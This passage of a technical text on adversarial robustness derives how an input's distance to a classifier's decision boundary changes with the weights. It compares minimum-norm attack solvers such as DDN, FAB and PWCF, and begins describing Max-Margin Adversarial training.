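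Finite differences closely match the formula. Raising $b$ from $-5$ to $-4.9$ increases the radius by exactly the predicted 0.02, to $20.1/5=4.02$. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.01 gives $20.03/5.00601\approx 4.00119$, compared with the predicted value of 4.0012. Raising the second from 4 to 4.01 gives about 4.00159, compared with 4.0016.

The same classifier has a different nearest point, and so a different gradient, in each norm:

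| Norm of the perturbation | Radius | Nearest boundary point | Divisor | Gradient in $w$ | Gradient in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 2.86 | (0.14, 1.14) | 7 | (0.020, 0.163) | 0.143 |
| $\ell_1$ | 5 | (3, −1) | 4 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.25 |

Increasing the second weight makes the input more robust to $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations but less robust to $\ell_1$ perturbations. In this example, an $\ell_1$ attacker puts the whole perturbation on the second coordinate, where a larger weight makes each unit of perturbation more effective.

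Rescaling $w$ and $b$ together leaves the radius at 4, and the gradient predicts this correctly. A 1% increase in all the parameters changes $w$ by $(0.03,0.04)$ and $b$ by $-0.05$, so the predicted change in radius is $0.12\times0.03+0.16\times0.04-0.2\times0.05=0$. For any network, multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the radius unchanged, because the logit margin at $\hat x$ stays at zero. At the original input, however, the 1% increase raises the logit margin from 20 to 20.2. Training on the logit margin of clean inputs can therefore appear to make progress by scaling up the scores, whereas the radius gradient is zero in that direction.

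### Why no second derivatives appear

The nearest point generally slides along the boundary as well as moving outwards. When the first weight in the example rises from 3 to 3.01, the nearest point moves from $(0.6,0.8)$ to about $(0.5942,0.8029)$, shifting 0.0064 along the boundary and only 0.0012 away from $x$. How far the point slides depends on second derivatives, but sliding does not change the radius to first order, because the boundary at the nearest point is perpendicular to the line back to $x$. Only the outward movement changes the radius to first order, and step 3 determines that movement from first derivatives alone.

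This works because the upper-level cost depends on the perturbation only through its size, which is what the lower level minimises. Not every upper-level loss has this property. Suppose the lower level still finds the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation but the upper level rewards its $\ell_\infty$ size. In the example the perturbation is $(-2.4,-3.2)$, so its $\ell_\infty$ size is 3.2. Raising the first weight by 0.01 reduces this to about 3.197, even though the $\ell_2$ radius grows. Following the radius gradient for that weight would therefore make the upper-level objective worse.

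An upper level of this kind needs the full response derivative. When the lower level minimises a function $\zeta(u,v)$ over $v$ without constraints, differentiating the condition $\nabla_v\zeta=0$ gives

$$\frac{dv^*}{du}=-\big(\nabla^2_{vv}\zeta\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{vu}\zeta,$$

which *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) states for functions that are strongly convex in $v$, so that the minimiser is unique. The radius problem has a constraint, so one has to differentiate both the optimality condition in step 1 and the boundary condition in step 3. The unknowns are the movement of the nearest point and the change in the multiplier:

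$$\begin{pmatrix}\nabla^2\|\delta^*\|+\lambda\nabla^2_{xx}m & g\\ g^\top & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}d\delta^*\\ d\lambda\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}\lambda\,\nabla^2_{x\theta}m\;d\theta\\ \nabla_\theta m\cdot d\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row is step 3, and the radius gradient uses only this row. The top row contains the curvature of the network in its inputs and the mixed derivatives between inputs and weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, the curvature matrix alone has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries per example.

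*Inexact bilevel stochastic gradient methods for constrained and unconstrained lower-level problems* (2021) lists conditions under which such a system has a well-defined solution. For the radius problem, which has one constraint, these conditions require a non-zero input-gradient, a positive multiplier and enough curvature to make $\delta^*$ a strict local minimum. The paper then substitutes the solution into the upper-level gradient to get what it calls the adjoint gradient. Computing this gradient requires solving one linear system per example instead of one per weight, but the system still contains second derivatives.

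Because second derivatives can be prohibitive to compute in high dimensions, *First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2024) develops methods that avoid them when the lower-level constraints are linear. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of fixed size is a linear constraint, but the condition $m(x+\delta,y;\theta)\le 0$ for a deep network is not. Training on the radius does not need the response derivative, but bi-level methods with other upper-level losses have to compute or approximate it.

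For the upper level, the code can multiply each example's logit margin at its nearest point $\hat x$ by $\varphi'(r)/\|g\|_q$, sum the results and take an ordinary gradient with respect to the weights. It must treat the nearest points and their coefficients as constants. If the gradient also included how the nearest points move with the weights, it would be zero, because the logit margin at the nearest point is zero for any weights.

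### Two published versions of the formula

Ding and colleagues derived the radius gradient for smooth norms, with a loss equal to the negative logit margin, $L=-m$. Their Proposition 2.1 reads

$$\nabla_\theta r=C\,\nabla_\theta L,\qquad C=\frac{\big\langle\nabla\|\delta^*\|,\,\nabla_\delta L\big\rangle}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|_2^2}.$$

The printed formula is missing a minus sign. In the linear example, $C$ is $5/25=0.2$ and the derivative of $L$ with respect to $b$ is $-1$, so the formula gives $-0.2$, although raising $b$ increases the radius. In the remark after the proposition, Ding and colleagues correctly advise gradient descent on the loss to increase the radius. Their training method does this, so the error does not affect it.

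The version with the dual norm comes from Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, the paper that introduced Dynamics-Aware Robust Training. They treat training as a continuous process in which the weights move with velocity $\theta'(t)$, and first derive the speed at which the boundary moves away from an input:

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x,y;\theta)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x,y;\theta)\|_q}.$$

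The velocity $\theta'(t)$ can come from any update rule, so the same expression can measure how ordinary adversarial training affects each example's radius. The gradient formula follows because the expression holds for every $\theta'(t)$. The paper's Theorem 4 gives this formula for any smooth function of the radius and for all $p$ from 1 to infinity.

Apart from the sign, the two formulas agree wherever both apply, because the optimality condition from step 1 reduces $C$ to $1/\|g\|_q$. They can give different values for $\ell_\infty$, because that norm has no gradient when several coordinates tie for the largest change, as they normally do at an $\ell_\infty$ nearest point. In the linear example, software that picks one of the tied coordinates would give $C=3/25=0.12$ or $4/25=0.16$, while the correct coefficient is $1/7\approx0.143$.

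Xu and colleagues treat $\ell_\infty$ separately and show that every coordinate with a non-zero gradient must change by the full radius at the nearest point. If one changed by less, the attacker could change it further to lower the logit margin, then shrink the whole perturbation. So when the radius grows by $dr$, each of these coordinates moves by $dr$ in the direction that lowers the margin, and together they lower it by $\|g\|_1\,dr$. Setting this equal to the increase caused by the new weights gives the formula with $q=1$.

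The proof has a gap at $p=1$ because it again treats the norm as differentiable. The $\ell_1$ norm has no gradient wherever a coordinate is zero, and the smallest $\ell_1$ perturbation typically leaves all coordinates but one at zero. The formula still works when a single coordinate has the largest gradient. The $\ell_1$ row in the table above matches the derivatives of the closed form $(3w_1+4w_2+b)/|w_2|$.

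The assumptions also differ. Ding and colleagues assume that the nearest point is unique, that the norm and the loss have continuous second derivatives near it, and that a matrix like the one in the system above has full rank. From these conditions they prove that the nearest point moves smoothly with the weights. Xu and colleagues require only first derivatives of the logit margin at the nearest point, but they assume the smooth movement instead of proving it. Their theorem covers more norms, although it does not establish when a real network satisfies that assumption.

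### Ties between nearest points

The distance from an input to the boundary is the smallest of its distances to the pieces of boundary around it. Each of those distances may vary smoothly with the weights, but the smallest can have a kink where two pieces tie for closest. In optimisation theory, this smallest distance as a function of the weights is called the value function of the lower-level problem. *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (2026) notes that reformulating a bi-level problem with its value function does not require the lower level to be convex, but leads to a nonsmooth problem.

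Suppose a classifier is correct for numbers between $c-1$ and $c+1$, and the input is 0. At $c=0$ both ends of the interval are at distance 1. The formula gives a derivative of $+1$ with respect to $c$ at the right-hand end and $-1$ at the left-hand end. Both are wrong, because the radius is $1-|c|$, which shrinks whether $c$ increases or decreases from 0.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar problems because training takes steps of finite size. If two pieces of boundary are at distances 4 and 4.01, an update that should add 0.1 to the radius adds only 0.01 unless it also pushes back the second piece. Training on the radius probably makes such cases more common, since it pushes back the nearest piece until another is equally near. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in high-dimensional spaces the nearest point is unlikely to move smoothly for long, because it can jump to a distant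 part of the boundary.

### Corners in ReLU networks

ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the logit margin of a ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. If the nearest boundary point is inside one of these pieces, the formula holds.

Some evidence suggests that linear estimates of distance work well on such networks. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) estimates the distance between the decision boundaries of two similar classifiers by dividing the difference in their outputs by the norm of the input-gradient, the same kind of ratio as in the radius gradient. The test used 200 data points that lay between the two boundaries, and networks ranging from 938 to about 6.4 million parameters. The estimate was typically accurate even for the smallest network and improved with network size. But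 the inputs had only ten coordinates and the points were already close to the boundary, so the result may not carry over to the nearest errors of an image classifier.

When a corner of the wrong region points towards the input, the corner is the nearest boundary point, and it remains so for a range of nearby inputs. For example, if inputs $(u,v)$ have logit margin $c-u+|v|$, the wrong region is a wedge with its tip at $(c,0)$. The radius at the origin is then $c$, and its derivative with respect to $c$ is 1. On either side of the tip, the input-gradient is $(-1,\pm1)$, with $\ell_2$ norm 1.41, so the formula gives a derivative of 0.71.

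Ding and colleagues have a weaker result for this situation. In Proposition 2.2, they state that for a deep ReLU network with a unique nearest point, some direction in weight space reduces the loss at that point, and that reducing this loss is guaranteed to increase the radius. The guarantee cannot hold for every direction that reduces the loss. For example, when $c=4$, moving the upper edge of the wedge 0.1 to the right and the lower edge 0.3 to the left puts the old tip at $(4,0)$ outside the wedge, so the network classifies it correctly and the loss there falls. But the new tip is at $(3.9,-0.2)$, and the radius drops from 4 to about 3.905. A ReLU network can produce this change with a single weight, because a hidden unit active on one side of a kink and inactive on the other affects the two edges differently.

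The logit margin also has kinks because it takes a maximum over the other classes. When two of those classes tie for the highest score, the gradient jumps from one to the other. Ding and colleagues found the resulting gradients unstable in practice. They train instead on a soft logit margin, which replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, as do Xu and colleagues. This removes the kinks between classes but not those from the ReLU units.

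### Flat slopes and vanishing boundaries

The radius gradient is divided by the norm of the input-gradient, so it becomes very large where the logit margin is nearly flat at the boundary. Suppose the input is at 0 and the logit margin near $u=2$ is $(u-2)^2-h$, which gives a small pocket of errors around that point. With $h=0.01$, the pocket begins at 1.9, where the slope is $-0.2$ and the derivative of the radius with respect to $h$ is $-5$. With $h=0.0001$, it begins at 1.99, where the slope is $-0.02$ and the derivative is $-50$. Once $h$ drops below zero, the pocket disappears and the radius jumps to the distance to the next nearest piece of the boundary.

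Xu and colleagues describe the same behaviour in general terms. When the boundary changes shape in this way, the nearest point can disappear, and the speed typically goes to infinity as that happens. Removing a pocket of errors is good for robustness, so the gradient points in a useful direction. However, an example whose divisor is 0.02 counts ten times as much in the weight update as one whose divisor is 0.2, and a step large enough to close the first example's pocket may do damage elsewhere.

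### Nearest points that are only local

Finding the nearest boundary point of a deep network is a non-convex problem, so a numerical search may return a point that is only locally nearest. The formula is still correct for such a point, as Xu and colleagues point out, but it describes how the distance to that piece of the boundary changes. If the search finds a piece at distance 5 and misses one at distance 3, following the gradient may push back the first piece and leave the radius at 3. Checking the gradients at a single point cannot rule this out, because the nearest points on both pieces satisfy the same optimality conditions.

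A search that stops at a boundary point which is not even locally nearest causes a different error. In the linear example, the point $(3,-1)$ lies on the boundary at $\ell_2$ distance 5. The formula would give a gradient in $w$ of $(0.6,-0.2)$ there, instead of $(0.12,0.16)$, so the derivative for the second weight has the wrong sign. A step along this false gradient, including its bias component, would still increase the radius, but by much less than a step of the same length along the true gradient.

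Xu and colleagues check for this by testing the optimality conditions. For $\ell_2$ they require a logit margin within 0.1 of zero and a cosine above 0.8 between the input-gradient and the direction back to the input. More than 90% of correctly classified points passed. The test is fairly lenient, since the point $(3,-1)$, whose cosine is exactly 0.8, only just fails.

The $\ell_\infty$ conditions are harder to meet because they apply to each coordinate. At least 90% of the coordinates that change by the full radius should have gradients of the right sign, and at least 80% of those that change by less should have gradients close to zero. About 85% of the points passed after 100 search iterations, but after 20 iterations hardly any met the second condition. A search short enough for training therefore usually stops before it reaches a point where the $\ell_\infty$ formula strictly applies.

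## Finding the nearest boundary point during training

The radius gradient formula assumes the nearest boundary point is known. Finding that point takes most of the computation in training on the radius, and any error in the point carries over into the weight update.

### Why the search is hard

Each PGD step takes little computation because clipping is enough to keep a perturbation within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ ball. In the radius problem, the ball is replaced by the set of misclassified inputs, which has no formula, is generally non-convex and may have many separate parts. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, projecting the original input onto this set means finding the nearest boundary point, so an algorithm that needed this projection at every step would have to solve the whole problem each time.

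For small ReLU networks an exact solution is possible. If a unit's input $s$ must lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, one binary variable $b$ describes its output $a=\max(0,s)$ exactly:

$$a\ge 0,\quad a\ge s,\quad a\le u\,b,\quad a\le s-l(1-b),\quad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $b=1$ forces $a=s$, and $b=0$ forces $a=0$. Everything else in the network is linear, so the radius problem becomes a mixed-integer program, and a solver can prove that no closer error exists. But in the worst case, each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of patterns to check, so 30 such units give about a billion. Liang and colleagues restrict the exact approach to small problems, certain networks and certain distances. Training needs a new solution for every example at every weight update, so it has to use approximate search.

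### What the solvers do in one iteration

Penalty methods move the constraint into the objective. The attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\big(0,\,m(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big),$$

with a change of variables that keeps the pixel values valid. One iteration runs the network forwards and backwards, takes a gradient step on this sum, and saves the perturbation if it is the smallest successful one so far. After each run, the attack raises $c$ if it found no error, lowers $c$ if it did, and starts again.

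The right value of $c$ depends on the radius, which is unknown. In the linear example from the previous section, the logit margin is 20 at the input and falls by 5 per unit of $\ell_2$ distance, so the radius is 4. At distance $t$ the sum is $t^2+c(20-5t)$. With $c=1$ its minimum is at $t=2.5$, where the margin is still 7.5, so the run fails. The minimum reaches the boundary only if $c$ is at least 1.6. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) report in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, that most implementations use 10,000 steps by default and search for $c$ over several runs.

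Other solvers repeatedly replace the network with a linear approximation. In one iteration, DeepFool computes the gradients of the scores at the current point and estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class $j$ as

$$\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_q}.$$

It then steps to the closest of these estimated boundaries. It stops at the first error it reaches, without looking for a closer one.

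FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, uses the same linear estimates but biases the search towards the original input. Each iteration projects both the current point and the original input onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. When the network misclassifies the new point, FAB records it and moves part of the way back towards the original before continuing.

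Suppose the input is at the origin and the logit margin at $(u,v)$ is $2-u-v^2$. The gradient at the origin is $(-1,0)$, so DeepFool steps to $(2,0)$, which is on the boundary, and stops at a distance of 2. The nearest boundary points are $(0.5,\pm1.22)$, at a distance of 1.32. A simplified FAB that repeatedly projects the origin onto the linear approximation would also get stuck at $(2,0)$. But if it starts from $(2,0.1)$, its next four points are at distances 1.97, 1.70, 1.34 and 1.32, which is why random restarts help.

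DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", stores the size of the perturbation as a separate number $\epsilon$. One iteration has three updates:

$$\tilde\delta=\delta_k+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2},\qquad \epsilon_{k+1}=(1\mp\gamma)\,\epsilon_k,\qquad \delta_{k+1}=\epsilon_{k+1}\frac{\tilde\delta}{\|\tilde\delta\|_2}.$$

The gradient sets only the direction of the step. The perturbation's size $\epsilon$ shrinks by a fixed percentage, 5% by default, if the current perturbation is successful, and grows by the same percentage if it is not. The perturbation therefore crosses the boundary back and forth while its direction improves. DDN works only for $\ell_2$, but FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends the idea to other norms. Until FMN finds a successful perturbation, it sets $\epsilon$ from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. Afterwards it adjusts $\epsilon$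 by a percentage that shrinks over the run.

### A general solver that checks its own answers

Liang and colleagues designed their solver, PWCF, for reliability. It adapts PyGRANSO, a general-purpose package for constrained problems whose functions may have kinks. For a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 pixel values has a lower and an upper limit, and the $\ell_\infty$ version adds the conditions $|\delta_i|\le t$, where $t$ is the perturbation size to minimise. Thousands of constraints slow the solver down, so PWCF uses constraint folding (the "CF" in its name) to replace each group of conditions $c_i\le 0$ with the single condition $\|\max(c,0)\|_2\le 0$. This condition holds exactly when all the conditions in the group do.

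In each iteration, PWCF linearises the constraints, estimates the curvature from past gradients, and solves a quadratic program to get a search direction. If that direction would not reduce the constraint violation enough, PWCF gives less weight to the perturbation's size and solves the program again. A line search then chooses the step length. For the radius problem on CIFAR-10, PWCF runs from ten random starts for 50 iterations each and continues from the most promising one for up to 4,000.

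PWCF stops when its result passes two tests. The feasibility test requires the total constraint violation to be below a tolerance. The stationarity test requires some weighted combination of recent gradients of the objective and the constraints to be close to zero, as it should be at a local solution. If PWCF reaches its iteration limit first, the total violation and the size of the combined gradient show how far the result is from passing. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022), which introduced PyGRANSO, contrasts this kind of stopping rule with the ad hoc iteration limits of more specialised methods.

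A boundary point can pass both tests without being even locally nearest. In the example above, $(2,0)$ passes because it lies on the boundary and the gradient there points straight back to the origin. However, the boundary points on either side of it are closer to the origin.

Liang and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01 for both tests when they measure running time. In the $\ell_\infty$ version, this could let a single pixel exceed $t$ by 0.01, a third of the mean radius they find on CIFAR-10. It is therefore safer to measure the perturbation on the returned image than to rely on $t$, and to check that the network misclassifies that image.

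### Errors in one direction

Since a successful perturbation gives only an upper bound on the radius, a weak solver's errors do not average out over many examples.

In training, overestimating an example's radius gives that example too little weight. Suppose the true radius is 3 and the solver returns 9. With a hinge loss capped at 8, the example contributes nothing to the weight update. With the loss $e^{-r/4}$, it gets about 4.5 times less weight than it should. If the solver finds no error, the estimated radius is infinite and the example contributes nothing under either loss.

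A weak solver in the max-loss form also overestimates robustness, because it returns a loss below the true maximum. But its perturbation cannot exceed the budget, and the cross-entropy loss normally still provides a gradient to train on when the attack fails. The weight update is then roughly an ordinary training step on a slightly altered image. This loses some robustness, but the example stays in the training objective.

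The max-loss form can fail completely. Liang and colleagues give the example of a network with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\max(\theta x',0)^2$, where the attacker chooses $x'$ between $-1$ and 1. At $\theta=1$ the worst input is $x'=1$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is 2. If the search stops at $x'=0$, where the loss is flat, that derivative is zero, so training makes no progress.

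In the same paper, Liang and colleagues checked the two forms against each other. They estimated the radii of CIFAR-10 images with PWCF, in the unusual norms $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_8$, then attacked the images in the max-loss form with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times each estimate. Perfect solvers would give a robust accuracy of 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger. The results were 98.33% and 13% for $\ell_{1.5}$, and 93.33% and 1% for $\ell_8$.

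At the smaller budget, each successful attack shows that the radius was overestimated, so nearly 7% of the $\ell_8$ estimates were at least 25% too large. At the larger budget, a successful perturbation is already known to exist, so the 13% must be failures of the max-loss search. Both errors make the network look more robust than it is.

### How large the errors are

AutoAttack's searches stop after a fixed number of iterations, by default 100 per run with five random starts. Liang and colleagues tested this limit with FAB and APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD. They allowed 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and recorded when each search reached its best value.

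The best stopping point varied from image to image, and the default limit usually ended the search too early. Even the longer limits may have been too short. However, the experiment recorded when the best value occurred, not how much it improved on the value at iteration 100, so the gain from searching longer could be small.

Comparing the radii gives a better idea of how large the error is. Liang and colleagues ran FAB, with its AutoAttack defaults, and PWCF on the same images, using networks adversarially trained with a perceptual distance. Lower radii are better because every valid estimate is an upper bound on the true radius.

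| Images | Norm | Mean radius, FAB | Mean radius, PWCF | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_1$ | 13.92 | 12.02 | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet-100 | $\ell_1$ | 435.4 | 408.1 | 70.55 |
| ImageNet-100 | $\ell_2$ | 6.75 | 6.71 | 0.758 |
| ImageNet-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

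On CIFAR-10, FAB's mean $\ell_1$ radius is 16% higher than PWCF's, and its median is 44% higher (10.50 against 7.29). FAB therefore overestimates $\ell_1$ radii substantially. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ the means are almost equal. (The paper also reports a mean $\ell_\infty$ difference of 0.0008 on CIFAR-10, which does not match its two identical means, but this is small as well.)

The two solvers have nearly equal mean radii but differ more on individual images. For $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, the difference between their radii has a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the mean radius. A few images may account for much of this, but wherever the solvers disagree, the one with the larger radius has missed a closer misclassified point. Training uses each example's radius separately, so errors in individual radii matter more than the averages.

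### How minimum-norm attacks rank

AttackBench gives a broader comparison. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The reference for each image is the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. An attack's score on a model is

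$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*},$$

where $A$ is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget for that attack, $A^*$ is the area for the reference, $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the reference causes an error on every image. An attack that always matches the reference scores 100%.

An attack can score high even when its radii have a sizeable error. The area is the mean radius, with each radius capped at $\epsilon_0$. With a clean accuracy of 100%, a ceiling of 2 and a reference mean of 0.5, an attack whose mean radius is 0.6 scores $1.4/1.5\approx 93\%$, although its mean radius is 20% above the reference. The reference radii are only upper bounds, so the true errors may be larger.

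APGD needs a fixed budget, so Cinà and colleagues run it at ten budgets per image. They double or halve the budget until the outcome changes and then bisect, much as Max-Margin Adversarial training does with PGD. With this search, APGD matches or beats the attacks designed to minimise the norm. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 models, DDN and APGD both score 92.9% for $\ell_2$, and FMN scores 90.8%. For $\ell_\infty$, the norm that most adversarial training uses, two versions of APGD lead with 97.6% and 97.5%. On ImageNet, one of these versions leads for $\ell_\infty$ with 99.2%, and DDN leads for $\ell_2$.

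Results vary widely between the models in these averages. The table gives $\ell_2$ scores on three of the CIFAR-10 models, using the same implementation of each attack for all three. The gradient-hiding model uses a defence that makes its gradients uninformative. The last column shows the average number of forward and backward passes on the adversarially trained model.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Gradient-hiding | Passes (forward / backward) |
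|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% | 999 / 999 |
| FMN | 97.5% | 96.4% | 81.2% | 999 / 999 |
| APGD with budget search | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.8% | 935 / 915 |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.2% | 360 / 1,619 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 801 / 799 |
| Trust region | 87.6% | 59.1% | 44.8% | 1,056 / 361 |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 3 / 19 |

FAB is nearly as good as DDN on the first two models but scores only 1.2% on the third. It still found errors for 98% of the images, but the low score means that most of its perturbations were about as large as the reference perturbation for the most resistant image, or larger. This is probably because FAB, like DeepFool, uses the size of the gradient to estimate how far away the boundary is. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top-ranked attacks take steps whose length doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

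Training on FAB's estimates could therefore reward a network for hiding its gradients, whether or not its boundary has moved.

An attack's score also depends on its implementation. On ImageNet, the original implementation of APGD scores 36.2% for $\ell_2$ and a later one scores 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while the later one uses a ratio of logit differences. The difference in scores is much larger than the gap between the leading attacks, so the choice of loss may matter more than the choice among those attacks.

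### The cost of a training step

DDN and FMN, like PGD, need one forward and one backward pass per iteration. Traditional training on CIFAR-10 uses seven PGD iterations, which take far fewer passes than a benchmark limit of 2,000.

FAB needs more computation because it linearly approximates the boundary with every other class. Its pass counts in AttackBench are consistent with about 180 iterations, each with two forward passes and one backward pass for each of the nine other classes in CIFAR-10. The table uses these figures to estimate the computation needed for the inner search on one example. It excludes the weight update, which adds one forward and one backward pass, and the extra backward pass needed to compute the divisor in the radius gradient.

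| Inner search | Iterations | Forward passes | Backward passes, 10 classes | Backward passes, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| DDN | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DDN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FAB | 20 | 40 | 180 | 1,980 |

Xu and colleagues say FAB requires too much computation for robust training, especially with many classes. Dynamics-Aware Robust Training instead searches for the nearest point on a soft boundary, so the computation does not depend on the number of classes.

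DDN with 20 iterations takes about three times as much computation as seven-step PGD, and with 100 iterations it takes about 14 times as much. Researchers have trained networks on DDN examples, so this is practical for small images. But 20 iterations may not be enough to reach the boundary from a poor starting size. If $\epsilon$ changes by 5% per iteration, halving it takes 14 iterations. If the search starts at $\epsilon=1$ and the true radius is 0.25, $\epsilon$ is still at least 0.36 after 20 iterations. A larger percentage would reach the boundary in fewer iterations but make the final size less precise.

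PWCF is too slow for routine training. It took about ten times as long as APGD to solve the max-loss form, although on average it was faster than FAB with AutoAttack's defaults, except for $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues suggest using it where reliability matters most and say it may not suit training.

Some attacks in AttackBench need far fewer passes, but they need more passes or become less accurate as the network becomes robust. On the undefended model, the trust-region attack scores 87.6% with only 54 forward and 27 backward passes. On the adversarially trained model, it uses more than 1,400 passes in total and finds an error for only 39% of the images. DeepFool needs few passes on both models, but its score falls from 67.2% to 50.0%. A solver that works well at the start of training could therefore become unreliable later.

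The number of iterations is the main obstacle to using the more recent attacks in training. FMN and PDPGD, which updates the perturbation and the penalty weight together, each need only one forward and one backward pass per iteration. But AttackBench evaluates them after about 1,000 iterations, and the attack that performs best then may not be the best after 20. Choosing a solver for training would require the same comparison at 10 to 50 iterations, repeated on networks at different stages of training.

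### Starting from the previous epoch's solution

Training visits each example once per epoch, so a solver could start from the perturbation it found in the previous epoch. If the weights have changed only a little since then, the nearest boundary point has usually moved only a little too, and a few iterations may be enough to correct the perturbation.

Storing a perturbation for every training image is manageable when the images are small. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images need 50,000 × 3,072 numbers, or about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, need about 770 gigabytes. If training uses random crops and flips, the stored perturbation has to undergo the same changes as the image.

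A more serious problem is that a warm start tends to follow the same piece of the boundary. Suppose the solver finds a piece at distance 3 and training pushes it back to 6, while another piece stays at 4. A search that starts from the old solution may stay on the first piece and return a radius of 6 instead of 4. Also running the solver from random starts every few epochs, and keeping the smallest perturbation found, would reduce this risk. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, the weights also change about 195 times between two visits to the same example, so the old solution may be of little use early in training.

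For DDN and FMN, it takes less memory to store only the radius, one number per example, and use it as the initial $\epsilon$. This removes most of the iterations spent finding the right size but does not fix the direction, so the search can still find a different piece of the boundary. AttackBench tests attacks on networks with fixed weights, so its rankings do not show how much any solver would gain from a warm start.

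## Max-Margin Adversarial training

At every weight update, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training looks for the point on the decision boundary nearest to each training image, then changes the weights to move the boundary away from the image at that point. Ding and colleagues posted the method in December 2018 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. The inner search is PGD followed by a one-dimensional search, so each update needs little more computation than an update in fixed-budget training.

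### The objective

MMA training treats correctly classified and misclassified examples differently. If $S^+$ is the set of examples the network currently gets right and $S^-$ the set it gets wrong, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-r(x_i,y_i;\theta)\big)\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}L(\theta,x_j,y_j),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\beta$ sets the balance between the capped hinge loss on the radius and ordinary training on the errors.

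The objective jumps when an example moves from one sum to the other. With an $\ell_2$ cap of 3 and $\beta=1$, an example that is only just correct has a radius near zero and contributes almost 3 to the objective. If it becomes only just wrong, it instead contributes its cross-entropy at the boundary, which is at most $\log 10\approx 2.3$ with ten classes. The objective therefore improves when the network makes this error. The jump does not affect gradient descent, which uses only the slope, but it makes the value of the objective a poor guide to how well training is going.

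### The soft logit margin

To remove the kinks between rival classes, Ding and colleagues replace the logit margin with the soft logit margin:

$$\tilde m(x,y;\theta)=z_y(x;\theta)-\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j(x;\theta)}.$$

The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the highest rival score and exceeds it by at most $\log(K-1)$, which is about 2.2 for ten classes. So $\tilde m$ is never larger than $m$. An attacker who moves away from a correctly classified input therefore reaches $\tilde m=0$ no later than $m=0$, and the distance to this soft boundary, the soft radius, is a lower bound on the true radius. Pushing the soft boundary farther from the input raises this lower bound.

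The bound can be loose. Suppose the true class scores 2 and the other two classes score 1.5 each. The logit margin is 0.5, so the prediction is correct, but the soft logit margin is $2-(1.5+\log 2)\approx-0.19$, which puts the input on the wrong side of the soft boundary.

Unlike the true boundary, the soft boundary also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all three scores by ten changes no prediction, but it raises the soft logit margin to $20-(15+\log 2)\approx 4.3$ and puts the input back on the correct side of the soft boundary. A network with more than two classes can therefore increase its soft radii by scaling up its scores, although each soft radius can only approach but not exceed the true radius.

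The soft logit margin fits well with standard training code because cross-entropy is a function of it:

$$L=\log\big(1+e^{-\tilde m}\big),\qquad \nabla L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla\tilde m,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true class. The second formula holds for gradients in the input and in the weights. An attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient moves in the same direction as one that follows the soft logit margin, and only the length of the gradient differs.

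### PGD followed by bisection

MMA training stores one number per training image, the size of the perturbation it last found for that image. The inner search, which Ding and colleagues call AN-PGD (for "adaptive norm"), starts from this size:

1. Run PGD on the image with the stored size as the budget, and keep the direction of the resulting perturbation.
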